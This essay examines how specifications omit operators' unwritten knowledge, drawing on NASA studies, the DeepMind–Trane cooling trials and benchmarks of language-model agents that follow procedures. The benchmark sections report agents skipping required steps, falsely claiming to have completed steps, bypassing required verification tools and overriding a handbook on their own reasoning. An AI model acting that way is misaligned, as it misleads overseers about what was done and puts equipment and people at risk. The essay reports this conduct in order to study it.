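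Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993) examined safety-related software errors that engineers found while testing two NASA spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. Many came from mistakes in recognising or understanding the requirements, and nearly half of those mistakes involved a missing requirement. Errors in a condition or limit, such as a wrong threshold, were especially serious, since 73 per cent of them were safety-related. Lutz recommended using formal specifications as well as ordinary language, and more informal communication between teams.

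These errors might support the idea that specifications omit what experienced people know. Lutz found that software developers often lacked information about the hardware, and that safety-related errors at the interfaces between components came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams. So at least some of the missing knowledge probably existed elsewhere in the organisation, but it may have belonged to hardware or systems engineers rather than the spacecraft's future operators.

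Later work suggests that some missing requirements are unknown to everyone. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied 189 critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. Operators filed a report whenever a spacecraft behaved unexpectedly, even if nothing had broken. Forty-four of the reports led to changes in the flight software, and 11 of those changes involved new requirements. Seven of the 11 dealt with rare events and four made up for hardware faults or limitations. In one case, an unexpected cloud of debris interfered with a spacecraft's ability to work out its position, and interviewing the operators before launch would hardly have produced a rule about that.

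Engineers who discover a new requirement sometimes add it to an operating procedure instead of the software. In their 2004 article, Lutz and Mikulski counted seven critical reports from flight and three from testing in which this happened. For example, one spacecraft had trouble when it sent two streams of data at once, so its operators received a procedure for sending one at a time. This was cheaper and less risky than changing flight software. But the software's specification still lacked the rule, so anyone who later used it to build an automatic controller would have left the rule out. Lutz and Mikulski recommended changing the software where possible, partly because operators sometimes fail to follow procedures. They also warned that this knowledge could be lost through staff turnover on long missions.

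Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* reviews 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly involving spacecraft and aircraft. In 40 per cent of them, additional code could have prevented the problem. Prokop judged that 16 per cent were "unknown-unknowns", which nobody could have discovered in advance with reasonable effort. Both figures are judgements made in hindsight, which makes missing code much easier to see.

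In one of the incidents, in 2007, F-22 fighter aircraft had a software error when crossing the international date line. Prokop asks whether the software should have had a written requirement to handle the crossing, or if realistic testing would have been a better way to find the error. The pilots and programmers presumably all knew about the date line, but nobody realized in time that it mattered for the software.

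None of these figures shows how many of the missing requirements operators already knew. Prokop left the root causes for further study, and the HSE percentages do not separate what operators knew from what nobody knew. To find out, researchers would have to check, for each missing requirement, whether any operator had already been following it. The statistics are good evidence that incomplete specifications cause serious failures, but they do not show how many of those failures better interviews would have prevented.

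### Rules about what must not happen

The rest period and the ban on opening a valve in cold weather are both prohibitions. In *What was Said, What was not Said*, Jahanian (2025), a functional safety engineer, argues that safety requirements for process plants tend to omit prohibitions. Jahanian writes about automatic safety systems, which shut equipment down or close valves when a plant becomes dangerous.

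In Jahanian's experience, the documents usually describe what such a system should do, such as closing a valve if the pressure in a tank exceeds 98 bar. They rarely include rules like "do not reset the trip relay while the pump is in emergency shutdown". One reason is that plant owners expect suppliers to know about possible faults and deal with them. But some faults are specific to a project, and the supplier's engineers may never have encountered them. If nobody writes a requirement down, designers don't implement it and testers don't check it.

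Jahanian recommends dividing responsibility between the plant's owner, who knows the operating constraints, and the supplier, who knows the technology. This would probably help at the cooling plant, because the chiller's supplier should know about the rest period and only the owner is likely to know about the clinic. The sensor error might still be missed, because the supplier has never seen this installation and the owner's managers may never have looked at the sensor at low flow.

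Jahanian also suggests inspecting the finished program for failures that the requirements do not mention. One method traces how a faulty input could pass through the code and produce an unwanted output. For the chiller, it could reveal that a sensor reading too high would cause an unnecessary start, but it could reveal that a start at minute 45 would damage the compressor only if someone had put that fact into the analysis. Jahanian has found such inspections valuable but offers no counts of incidents or omissions, so the article provides an experienced engineer's judgement about where to look rather than a measurement of the problem.

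### Automatic translation

Automating the translation could save a lot of work, because a plant may have thousands of pages of procedures. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) turns nuclear operating procedures into actions on a control room's computer screens. It does not use a language model or produce temporal logic. The researchers first recorded where people clicked, then mapped by hand how the buttons and menus fit together. Given a written step, AutoGraph finds the matching item on this map, works out the path to it and makes the clicks. If the path has several stages, it flags the step as one where an operator might make a mistake.

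A short instruction in a procedure, such as "normalize system X", may require several actions on different screens. AutoGraph addresses this problem. Xiao and colleagues tested it with six graduate students on a simulator of a Chinese nuclear plant, using five scenarios with 29 steps in total, and reported that it significantly reduced the time needed to complete tasks.

But the test examined how the students carried out the written steps, not whether the steps were right. The researchers told the students to follow the procedure in order and offered a reward to the fastest. The students were not experienced operators with habits of their own, and had no reason to depart from the text. If AutoGraph were given the cooling plant's manual, it could find the chiller's start button quickly and accurately, and the harmful restart would happen sooner.

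Language models can handle much more varied sentences, and a current model should have little trouble translating the chiller instruction. They are less reliable on harder translations, as the case studies in scientific computing and the audit of Lean specifications found. Those studies dealt with mathematics and small programs, where the text was supposed to contain everything that mattered. Translating operating procedures has the added difficulty that the text leaves things out.

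A translation is accurate to the text if the formula allows the same behaviours as the sentence. It is accurate to practice if the formula also captures the restrictions and exceptions that competent operators apply. The chiller formula is accurate only to the text.

Most of the obvious tests of a translator measure only how closely it follows the text. For example, researchers might collect sentences from manuals, ask experts to write a formula for each, and count how often a language model produces an equivalent one. For the chiller, the correct answer would be the formula that forces a restart by minute 45, and a model that added the rest period would be marked wrong. Improving the model's score would not make this specification safer, and might make the model less likely to generate useful questions.

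A test of whether a formula matches practice would have to start from specific situations. Researchers could, for example, describe the plant at minute 40, ask experienced operators what a controller may do, and check whether the formula agrees. This would take much longer than checking the formula against the written procedure, which is at least a fixed standard, and operators may disagree with each other or have bad habits. But *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research review, points out that checking whether requirements are complete takes a thorough understanding of their constraints, limitations and risks. Showing operators the finished formula instead would not be easy, since many people find such formulas hard to read.

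Language models may be more helpful as critics than as translators. In *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems*, Marron and Harel (2026) asked ChatGPT 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to criticise videos of robots, drones and other machines, to find unstated assumptions that might also matter to engineers working on a different system. The models typically produced 10 to 20 points per video. One point, about an industrial robot closing a valve or flipping a switch, was whether the robot had confirmed that the action had worked. The designers of the fire-water alarm could have benefited from a similar question about whether the pressure reading confirmed that water was available.

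Marron and Harel judged all the points relevant, including some that human observers had missed at first. People also noticed things that the models had missed, sometimes because the models processed only one frame per second. These early results come from a few videos, and the researchers did not measure how many hidden assumptions the models missed. They plan to test whether the method improves real projects.

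At the cooling plant, a language model would probably have the least trouble identifying the rest period. Many compressors need time between starts, so a model trained on chiller textbooks and manuals could ask whether this compressor does. It might also ask whether the sensor is accurate, but it could not work out from general knowledge that the error is 1.5 °C and occurs only at low flow. It would have little reason to ask about the clinic unless someone mentioned that the chiller and the clinic share a power supply.

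## How an AI controller behaves under an incomplete specification

Operators at the invented cooling plant phone the clinic before they start the standby chiller, even if no written rule requires it. As long as they run the plant, the gap in the manual does little harm. An AI controller has only the rules, measurements and goals that its designers gave it, so it may not make the call. If the controller is also an optimiser, meaning it searches for the action with the best score, it may choose actions that save money and break no rule but that no operator would have taken.

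### Why an omission matters more with an optimiser

Suppose the records allow a load of 400 amps on the unusually thin wire that one of von Meier's interviewees described. The wire can safely carry only 320 amps, and the operators who know about it stay below 300. A specification copied from the records sets the limit 80 amps too high, but nobody notices the error because the operators never approach that limit.

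Suppose a controller minimises the cost of electricity, and power that arrives over this wire is cheaper than power from elsewhere. Every extra amp lowers the cost, so the controller will load the wire to exactly 400 amps, the most it is allowed, whenever demand is high enough. If the savings ran out at 250 amps, perhaps because of energy lost in the wire, the controller would stop there and the error would remain harmless. A missing rule therefore matters most when breaking it helps the controller achieve its objective.

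A controller scored on energy or output can often improve its score by dropping precautions, and only a written rule prevents it from doing so. Resting pump B, for example, leaves the plant with one pump, phoning the clinic takes time, and a safety margin leaves capacity unused. Rasmussen argued that people are under similar pressure, but an operator who knows about the thin wire also knows what will happen if it burns out.

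Conventional automatic controllers follow fixed instructions instead of optimising, and these instructions keep a plant within conditions that its staff have seen many times. A missing rule can stay harmless for years under such a controller, as it can under human operators.

If designers respond by adding every cautious rule they can think of, the controller may eventually have no allowed actions left, because each new rule can only remove actions, not add them. This happened several times in trials of a real cooling controller.

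### The DeepMind, Google and Trane trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building control systems. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions which ones work well. The companies had already used a similar method to cool Google's data centres. The new trials took place at a university, where one plant cooled several buildings, and at a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

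Every five minutes, the AI controller considered up to about 100,000 combinations of settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. It discarded any combination that broke one of 59 "action constraints", which limited the settings themselves, for example by capping a chiller's target temperature. Another 24 "observation constraints" limited the resulting measurements, which the controller could only predict, such as the temperature of the water supplied to the buildings.

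The controller used ten neural networks, trained on data from the plant, to predict each combination's energy use and the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach in the next 15 minutes. It then added a margin equal to the standard deviation of the ten predictions. Suppose the limit for the supply water is 45 °F (7.2 °C) and the average prediction is 44.5 °F. If the standard deviation is 0.7 °F, the total is 45.2 °F, so the controller rejects the combination. If it is 0.3 °F, the total is 44.8 °F and the controller keeps the combination.

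The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after applying a similar penalty for uncertainty. Five per cent of the time, it instead tried a promising combination whose results were uncertain, to learn from it.

Unlike an operator's margin, this one covers only the listed measurements and depends on how much the networks disagree, so it should shrink as they learn. The controller leaves no margin for a danger that nobody listed. Its occasional experiments could add to this risk, because they favour actions that the plant's staff may never have seen.

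One of the listed rules closely resembles the invented chiller's rest period. The chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours, to avoid wear from frequent switching. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team wrote separate rules to decide how many chillers should run. If nobody had mentioned the two-hour limit, the controller could hardly have learned it, because damage that builds up over months does not appear in the next 15 minutes of energy data.

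To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the AI controller and Trane's existing controller for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The AI controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. It broke the observation constraints about as often as Trane's controller did. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the equipment was near full capacity and the controller had fewer options.

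These are good results against a strong baseline, since engineers had tuned the existing controller before the trials. Some of the savings came from settings the old controller did not use. The old one kept the water that carries heat away from the chillers at a fixed target temperature, whereas the AI controller often made this water colder. The cooling towers then used more power, but the chillers' power use fell by a larger amount.

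### Running at the limit

The AI controller also learned to bring the supply water right up to its 45 °F limit. A sensor in the main supply pipe determined whether the water met the limit, but each chiller used its own sensor to reach its target. At times a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the one in the main pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F produced water that the main sensor measured at 43 °F. The controller then set the chiller to 47 °F, which raised the main reading to exactly 45 °F.

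Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it was one if the main sensor was right. In that case, the extra 2 °F of cooling came from a faulty reading and wasted energy. But the controller would have learned the same behavior if the main sensor had been the faulty one. The water would then have been 2 °F too warm while every constraint appeared to be satisfied. Under the old settings, the disagreement between the sensors would have acted as an accidental safety margin, which the new controller removed because doing so saved energy.

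An operator might also have raised the setting to 47 °F after noticing the difference. A careful one would probably have wanted to find out which sensor was wrong before changing the setting, but the controller's goal gave it no reason to do so.

### Rules that left no permitted action

Facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they could not list every constraint in advance. They had never needed to state their constraints so exactly before the team drew up the list with them for the AI controller. Some constraints were complicated. For example, one temperature limit combined six other quantities, some of which the managers might change over time.

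Several constraints seemed reasonable separately but conflicted with each other. During some control cycles, the controller filtered out every combination it could have chosen. It then handed the plant back to Trane's controller, and a person had to switch the AI controller on again. The engineers worked out which constraints conflicted and asked Trane and the facility managers which ones they needed.

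The team found other excess rules by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, Trane's controller took an action in the same building that the AI controller would have chosen if a rule had not forbidden it. This gave the team good reason to think the rule was too strict, and they relaxed it with Trane's help. Some observation constraints were so tight that both controllers kept breaking them.

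Relaxing a rule can also create a gap in the specification, since an overly strict limit may protect something that nobody has written down. For example, a cap that keeps water flow unnecessarily low might also protect an old valve. The existing controller's use of an action is decent evidence that the action is safe, but the evidence is weaker if the controller uses it only rarely or in mild weather.

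This comparison is much less useful for finding missing rules. Engineers can find an excess rule by looking for things the old controller does that the new one cannot. A missing rule would show up among the things the new controller does that the old one never did, but there would be a great many of these because the new controller was meant to find better settings. Someone who knew the plant would have to work out which were dangerous.

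### What the trials reveal about missing rules

Luo and colleagues report no damage caused by a missing rule, and most of the specification errors they describe were excess rules. This is encouraging, but excess rules are easier to notice because they leave the controller with no options or make it perform worse than the one it replaced. A missing rule may lower energy bills and trigger no alarms until something breaks.

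Other protections may also have hidden some omissions. The building's control system ran its own safety checks and could change an action before it reached the equipment. Trane and the AI team could each switch the AI controller off if its recommendations worried them. These sensible precautions make it hard to know how the controller would have behaved with only its 83 constraints. Three months is also a short time to observe gradual wear.

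The baseline was another automatic controller with fixed rules, so the trials did not compare an optimiser with experienced operators. Some of the operators' knowledge had probably gone into those fixed rules, and the managers supplied more when they helped write the constraints. The trials cannot show how much either group left out.

*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) presents prototypes in which language models plan and control production tasks through a digital twin, a software model that exchanges data with the real machinery. Their commands were highly accurate, but Xia notes that the prototypes depend on precise digital descriptions of the equipment and that people still have to intervene in safety-critical conditions. An agent of this kind would have no information about the thin wire unless someone had included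 the wire in the digital twin.

Language models can also advise operators without controlling anything. *SOPRAG* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds the right written procedure for people who run data centres, liquid cooling and other facilities. If an operator reports overheating, the system tries to match the procedure to the likely cause. A person still carries out the steps, and an experienced operator can add whatever the manual lacks.

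### Agents that follow written procedures

Companies are also giving operating procedures directly to language-model agents, which read the text and carry out the steps with software tools. Most of the research on such agents covers office work, such as approving expenses or registering patients. Unlike the cooling controller, these agents usually do not search thousands of options for the cheapest, but they can still act on an incomplete procedure.

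Amazon Science's *SOP-Bench* gives the example of a hospital's patient registration procedure, which includes two separate steps for verifying insurance but doesn't explain how to do it or why it happens twice. An experienced clerk knows that one step confirms the patient's coverage with the insurer and the other checks for mistakes in the hospital's own records. An AI agent has to guess, and might reasonably skip the second step as a repetition.

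*Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (Nakayama, Sota and colleagues, November 2026) argues that such gaps are normal because companies keep procedures short for human readers, which leaves them "rarely complete enough for direct automation". One example requires a manager's approval for expenses above $250, but an agent also has to know whether an expense of exactly $250 counts, who the manager is and how to send the request. A developer can add these details to the agent's program, but they may all be lost if the company later raises the threshold to $300 and someone regenerates the program from the procedure.

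One solution is to keep the missing details in a separate document and generate the program from both that document and the written procedure. In a test with three workflows, the expense procedure was 21 lines long, but a clarified version and the additional document together came to about 446 lines. In a later test with revised procedures, the stored details covered 79.5 per cent of the new gaps.

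In the main result, the share of regenerated programs judged equivalent to a developer's corrected version rose from 12 to 58 per cent across eight workflows. The share rose because the researchers gave the judge, itself a language model, more information about which differences mattered, so the increase doesn't show that the programs themselves improved. With the separate document alone, the share was 29 per cent.

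It is also unclear how much of the added detail counts as operators' knowledge. A language model wrote the original expense procedure, and the researchers adapted the other workflows from examples published by Indeed, a job site. A developer then filled the gaps with help from an automated list of missing information. The resulting expense rules included a schedule of reminders and four levels of backup approver. These rules are plausible, but the researchers had no actual finance office to compare them with. A developer who filled gaps this way for a power station might write a convincing rule that no operator follows.

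### Scores on SOP-Bench

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2026), the source of the insurance example, tested 11 language models on 2,411 tasks based on procedures written by experts at Amazon. The tasks used simulated tools with known correct answers. Claude 4 Opus had the highest average score, 72.4 per cent, in an agent that alternated between written reasoning and actions. The same model scored 68.2 per cent in a simpler agent. The best score for each procedure ranged from 57 per cent for checking business customers to 100 per cent for registering patients.

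Recent papers, including the one by Nakayama and colleagues, still quote out-of-date averages of 27 and 48 per cent from the first version of *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025).

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, report higher scores from tests in July and August 2026. They used four models with downloadable weights and rewrote the procedures to be more exact. In 85.5 per cent of trials, the strongest model, Kimi K2.5, answered correctly and used at least half of the expected tools. More capable models were already available, so an agent could probably score higher now.

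DeepSeek V3.2 answered 61 per cent of tasks correctly with the original procedure and 83 per cent with the rewritten one. Schabert and Peters had tried only inserting words such as "MUST", which made almost no difference. The successful version also specified which tool to use at each step, the thresholds for decisions and what to do in unusual cases.

This is strong evidence that many of the failures came from the procedures. The size of the gain is less certain, because Schabert and Peters corrected some of the rewritten procedures after pilot runs on the same tasks they later used for testing. They also knew the correct answers they were working towards, whereas a plant's engineers would have to learn the missing thresholds from someone.

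### Failing to follow a procedure and following a bad one

An agent can fail because it does not follow its procedure, or because it follows a procedure that is wrong or incomplete. The two problems can look the same in a table of scores, but a better model or stricter supervision may solve only the first.

Agents sometimes depart from a procedure that would have worked. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests them on aircraft emergencies in a simulated cockpit. A review of 557 failed attempts by four models found that some agents skipped required steps or claimed to have completed steps they had not. Some used their own reasoning to justify not following the pilot's handbook. For example, one agent restoring electrical power left the standby battery off because it associated the battery with the procedure for an electrical fire.

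Similar failures were common on a separate benchmark from the University of California, Santa Barbara, confusingly called SOPBench. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) classifies 79 per cent of the labelled failures there as procedural and 8 per cent as problems with carrying out actions or using tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 73.1, with an additional set of instructions that the researchers had optimised using test results. Such instructions can teach an agent to do steps in the right order, but not to take a precaution that the test does not check.

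An AI agent can reach the correct answer without following the procedure. In the SOP-Bench task of checking business customers, Schabert and Peters found that between 31 and 49 per cent of each model's correct answers came from runs in which the agent used none of the required verification tools. A score based on answers alone would count these runs as successes. Similarly, a control-room operator could correctly report that a valve is closed without checking it.

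To prevent this, Schabert and Peters gave agents one step at a time and released the next only after the agent reported that it had finished. The share of trials in which agents used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95 per cent, depending on the model, to 95–99 per cent. But the three more capable models' overall share of correct answers fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. They did especially badly on some procedures with many branches, where it helps to see later steps.

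When agents followed the procedures more strictly, errors in the procedures also did more damage. Schabert and Peters warn that a poorly specified procedure will produce "consistent but wrong execution". In a customer service task, agents escalated cases they should have marked as resolved, because the procedure put the test for escalation first. The step-by-step records made the error easy to find, and another AI agent corrected the order in under a minute.

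A task about inspecting warehouse packages had a worse problem, a bug in one of the simulated tools. Agents that followed the procedure faithfully got the wrong answer in 41 per cent of cases because of it. Agents that could see the whole procedure did better, because some of them bypassed the tools. The researchers excluded this task from their results. The same thing happens in real workplaces, such as the chemical plant where workers had to depart from procedures that contained errors.

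Other failures come from instructions that don't cover the situation. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) groups failed runs by what the agent's instructions had left out. In one set of research tasks, the instructions did not explain how to handle tool errors, such as a web page that would not load. This problem appeared in 61 per cent of failed runs and 30 per cent of successful ones, so agents could often recover from the omission, but not reliably.

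Formal verification would help with an agent that skips steps, but not with one whose procedure is wrong. As agents become better at following procedures, a larger share of the remaining failures will probably come from errors in the procedures.

### Whether agents notice that a rule is missing

An incomplete specification would be much less dangerous if agents stopped to ask when they noticed a gap, but current agents often don't. *AM-Bench* (2026) measures what happens when researchers remove information from an agent's instructions or make it ambiguous. When the goal was unclear, agents completed far fewer tasks, partly because some paused to ask for what they needed. When a constraint was unclear or missing, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points.

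Some of that fall is unavoidable, since nobody can reliably obey a rule they have not seen. The contrast is still worrying, because an agent has a reason to ask about a missing goal, without which it can't easily finish the task. It can finish without knowing a constraint, however, and may never discover that one existed.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes five cases in which an instruction had an ambiguous verb. For example, a request to "reconcile" records might mean reporting the differences or changing the records. No model pointed out the ambiguity before acting. Some happened to choose the less risky meaning, which the paper calls "safety-by-luck". Five selected cases do not show how often agents fail to ask.

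The harm a wrong guess can do depends on what the agent controls. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) notes that a wrong guess in a question-answering test only produces a wrong answer, while an agent that manages software may delete the wrong branch of a project or restart the wrong system. The tasks in that benchmark are easy to complete but hard to complete safely, which is also true of restarting pump B.

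Designers can instruct an agent to ask whenever it is unsure, which would probably catch some ambiguous instructions. This is less likely to help with pump B, because "start pump B" is clear and gives the agent little reason to be unsure. An agent that asked before every action would catch the missing twenty-minute wait only if the person answering remembered it, and operators would soon tire of the questions.

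## Learning unwritten practice by observation and structured interviews

Engineers can try to collect operators' precautions before they write the specification, rather than rely on an operator to remember the right one when an agent asks. Psychologists, safety researchers and sociologists have developed several methods for this. Each focuses on something different, such as a past incident, a skill, the manual or a simulated fault, so each tends to bring out different rules.

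The invented cooling plant is a useful test case because its operators rest the standby chiller for 120 minutes after it stops, even though the manual requires them to start it within five minutes if the water reading exceeds 9 °C.

### Going over one incident several times

Gary Klein and colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, partly through interviews with fire commanders. An interviewer and an experienced person go over one difficult incident four times, which usually takes about two hours.

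On the first pass, the operator tells the story with few interruptions. At the cooling plant, the story might be about a hot afternoon when the operator had to ask people in two office buildings to use less cooling.

On the second pass, they build a timeline. The standby chiller stopped at 14:20, the reading passed 9 °C at 15:10, and the operator restarted the chiller at 16:20. The manual allows five minutes to restart the chiller after the reading passes 9 °C, but the operator took 70. Someone describing the usual routine would probably not mention the delay, but it is obvious on a timeline.

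On the third pass, the interviewer asks about each decision. The question "What stopped you from starting the chiller at 15:10?" should lead the operator to say that it had been off for only 50 minutes. The interviewer can then ask how long it needs to stay off, how the operator knows, and what happens if it starts too soon.

On the fourth pass, the interviewer changes the facts and asks, "What if the main chiller had failed at 15:30?" or "What if the clinic had been in the middle of an operation?" The answers help settle whether protecting the compressor should take priority over cooling the water.

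*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005), a collection of question templates for researchers, includes a shorter version. Its questions start with the person's most recent problem, and a later one covers when the person looked at written guidance and whether they had to modify it.

The method needs a suitable incident. If the operators have always scheduled the chiller so that nobody wants to restart it early, no timeline will contain the 70-minute delay. People also tend to remember dramatic events, and they may later give neater reasons for their actions than they had at the time. The method is therefore good for learning how operators handle trouble, but poor at revealing the precautions that prevent it.

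### Asking about skills and procedures

Applied cognitive task analysis is a simplified set of interviews for interviewers who aren't specialists in psychology. Laura Militello and Robert Hutton described it in a 1998 paper. The interviewer first asks the expert to divide a task into three to six steps and identify those that need difficult judgements. In a "knowledge audit", the interviewer then asks for examples of particular skills, such as noticing that something is wrong. Finally, the expert works through a scenario, explaining what they would do at each point, which cues matter and what mistakes a beginner might make. The interviewer summarises the answers in a table of difficult judgements, the reasons they are difficult, common errors and useful cues.

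The opening question could lead an operator to leave out the chiller, since waiting two hours is not difficult. The question about beginners is more promising, because an operator may well answer that a new colleague would restart the chiller too soon.

In Hoffman's version of the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks whether the equipment has ever indicated one thing when the person's own judgement suggested another. This question could bring out the cooling plant's sensor error, which operators might not mention if asked for rules. In a project on weather forecasting, one forecaster predicted when fog would clear by counting the visible floors of downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman doubted that anyone would allow such a rule in a formal procedure, however useful it was.

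An interviewer can also go through the written procedures with an experienced operator. Following Hoffman's template, the interviewer asks what each procedure is for, what triggers it, how often the operator has looked at the document, and whether they really do it that way. In the forecasting project, this took about five minutes per procedure. At that rate, one pass through 600 procedures would take 50 hours, although many plant procedures are longer than a forecaster's. Hoffman recommends a second round of interviews to fill gaps, and more than one interviewee where people specialise.

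People asked about a tool's deficiencies may say nothing at first. Hoffman found that they had often discovered a deficiency without ever thinking about it explicitly, and mentioned it only after patient further questions. An interviewer who moves on after a few seconds, or sends the questions as a form, will probably miss these answers.

Going through the manual with operators can fail to reveal missing rules, because a precaution may not belong to any procedure. It also encourages operators to repeat the text. Hoffman suggests that researchers avoid reading the procedures at first if they want to use them to check their other findings. An engineer could follow this advice by asking about incidents before bringing out the manual.

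### Thinking aloud and replaying a simulation

Researchers can create a situation in a simulator, whereas in an interview they rely on someone remembering it. Operators may explain their thinking as they work, or watch a recording afterwards and explain what they were doing. The recording suits crews better because they need to talk to each other during a fault.

Researchers could set up the cooling plant's simulator so that 40 minutes after the standby chiller stops, the reading passes 9 °C. An operator who leaves the chiller off shows the unwritten practice without having to describe it, and the researcher can ask about it during the replay. This works even if the simulator doesn't represent damage to the compressor, because the operator already knows about it. But a designer who had never heard of the rest period would choose this scenario only by luck.

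The records take a lot of work to analyse. According to Hoffman, an experienced typist needs seven to ten hours to transcribe each hour of thinking aloud, so eight two-hour sessions would take 112 to 160 hours. Researchers then sort the statements into categories, such as goals and observations, and often have a second person repeat the sorting, aiming for at least 85 per cent agreement. Automatic transcription has since removed much of the typing, but somebody still has to interpret unclear remarks such as "that one's a bit high".

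Hoffman cites two comparisons in which this full analysis was slow and produced less information about a field's concepts than more artificial exercises, such as card sorting. An engineer looking for unwritten rules could skip most of the analysis and review only the moments when operators did something unexpected.

These methods can also be used with many more people than usual. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through four simulated emergencies and then explained their decisions in interviews. One difficulty was getting a large, scattered team of interviewers to use the same technique.

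### Mapping what the work depends on

Cognitive work analysis, which grew out of Rasmussen's research on nuclear safety, starts with the plant instead of the operator's memory. Analysts use documents and interviews to fill in a grid. Its columns run from the whole system to single components, and its rows run from the system's goals through its functions to its physical parts. Later stages examine the tasks, the strategies people use, how they divide the work and what skills they need.

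At the cooling plant, the compressor would appear near the bottom of the grid, and the analyst would ask what it is for and what limits it. The manufacturer's engineer could then supply the compressor's rest period even if every operator forgot it. The method is less likely to reveal local oddities, such as the wire that was thinner than the records showed, unless someone who knows about them helps fill in the grid.

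Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, used cognitive work analysis to help derive requirements for automation that would take over part of the work of two airline pilots. They studied how pilots in a crew work together, identified tasks the automation would have to take on, and restated these as properties the system must have. Their categories included communicating with the crew and consulting reference material. This is close to what an engineer would have to do for a control room. The project aimed to identify requirements and gaps in existing safety methods, so it shows how work analysis can lead to a specification, but it did not test how much is lost in the process.

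Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) focuses on how activities depend on each other. The analyst lists everything people and machines do to keep the plant running and describes each activity, or "function", under six headings. The table applies these headings to starting the standby chiller.

| Heading | Question | Answer at the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What sets it off? | The water reading passes 9 °C |
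| Output | What does it produce? | Colder water and a brief drop in voltage |
| Precondition | What must be true first? | The chiller has rested for 120 minutes |
| Resource | What does it need while it runs? | Electricity |
| Control | What guides it? | The manual |
| Time | What time limits apply? | It must start within five minutes |

In this case, an operator who described the job as "the reading goes high and we start the chiller" would still have to answer the question about preconditions. The analyst also has to connect the functions by tracing every precondition to something else in the model. For the chiller to be rested, someone has to leave it off, so the analyst would ask who keeps track of the two hours and what happens if another shift takes over. Asking who the voltage drop affects could likewise lead to the clinic and the phone call.

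The next step is to consider how each function varies, for example by happening too early or too late, and how those variations might combine. A late shutdown in the morning could push the rest period into the hottest part of the afternoon. The plant would then be without its spare chiller when it needs it most, even though no single person had done anything wrong.

FRAM's six headings are fairly close to the parts of a formal rule, and Yang, Tian and Zhao (2017) checked a FRAM model of air traffic management with formal verification software. A consistency check can find a precondition that nothing in the model produces, but not one that nobody mentioned. An operator who no longer notices the wait before a step may answer a question about its preconditions with "nothing, we just start it". A model of a whole plant also needs many functions, so analysts have to decide which ones to ask about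 carefully under all six headings.

### Watching the work and joining in

Ethnographers spend long periods with the people they study, watching, asking questions and sometimes doing the work themselves. In a control room, they produce field notes, recordings, drawings and a detailed account of how the crew works during a shift. The field studies of control rooms showed that ethnographers can notice habits that operators no longer notice, but they may wait months for a rare event. Hughes's group at Lancaster also tried shorter "quick and dirty" studies, which gave designers a general understanding of a workplace.

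*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the six months two doctoral students spent in a multinational company's security operations centre, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks. The study had 18 participants, including managers. Everyone worked remotely, so the students observed through video meetings, shared screens and text messages. They also did some of the analysts' tasks and built tools based on language models to help with those tasks.

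One tool wrote searches of the company's security logs. The students first gave it examples from the software vendor's website and one they had written after investigating an alert themselves. The tool worked less well when it did not use the students' example, and analysts complained that it disrupted their work. They had similar complaints about the vendor's own tool.

The students then added a separate box for pasting in logs and asked the analysts for examples from their own work. The analysts were slow to send these because they were busy, until the centre's director told them to contribute. Afterwards, analysts reported using the tool more and finding it less disruptive.

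This supports the view that vendor documents left out something the analysts needed. It is unclear how much the analysts' examples helped on their own, because the log box arrived at about the same time and there was no comparison group. The researchers were also studying how their own tools were received. The work took a full person-year (two people for six months), plus the analysts' time, and useful searches are easier to collect than a list of everything analysts know not to do.

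### From field notes to requirements

Ethnographers and engineers have found it hard to use each other's work. In the early 1990s, Hughes and other Lancaster sociologists studied air traffic controllers while software engineers, including Ian Sommerville, designed a prototype display. The engineers wanted short statements they could build from, but the sociologists wrote long descriptions and were reluctant to simplify them or judge which details mattered. Much of the knowledge passed between them in meetings, where the engineers asked the sociologists about the fieldwork and sent them back with new questions.

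Air traffic controllers kept details of each flight on paper strips, which they arranged by hand. A computer could easily have sorted the strips, but handling them drew the controllers' attention to each new flight and its possible conflicts with others. An engineer could turn this practice into the requirement "controllers must sort the strips by hand". That would be accurate for the paper display but pointless in a system without human controllers, where the real requirement would be to check each new flight against the others. A field note that is going to become a rule for a machine therefore needs to include the purpose of the practice.

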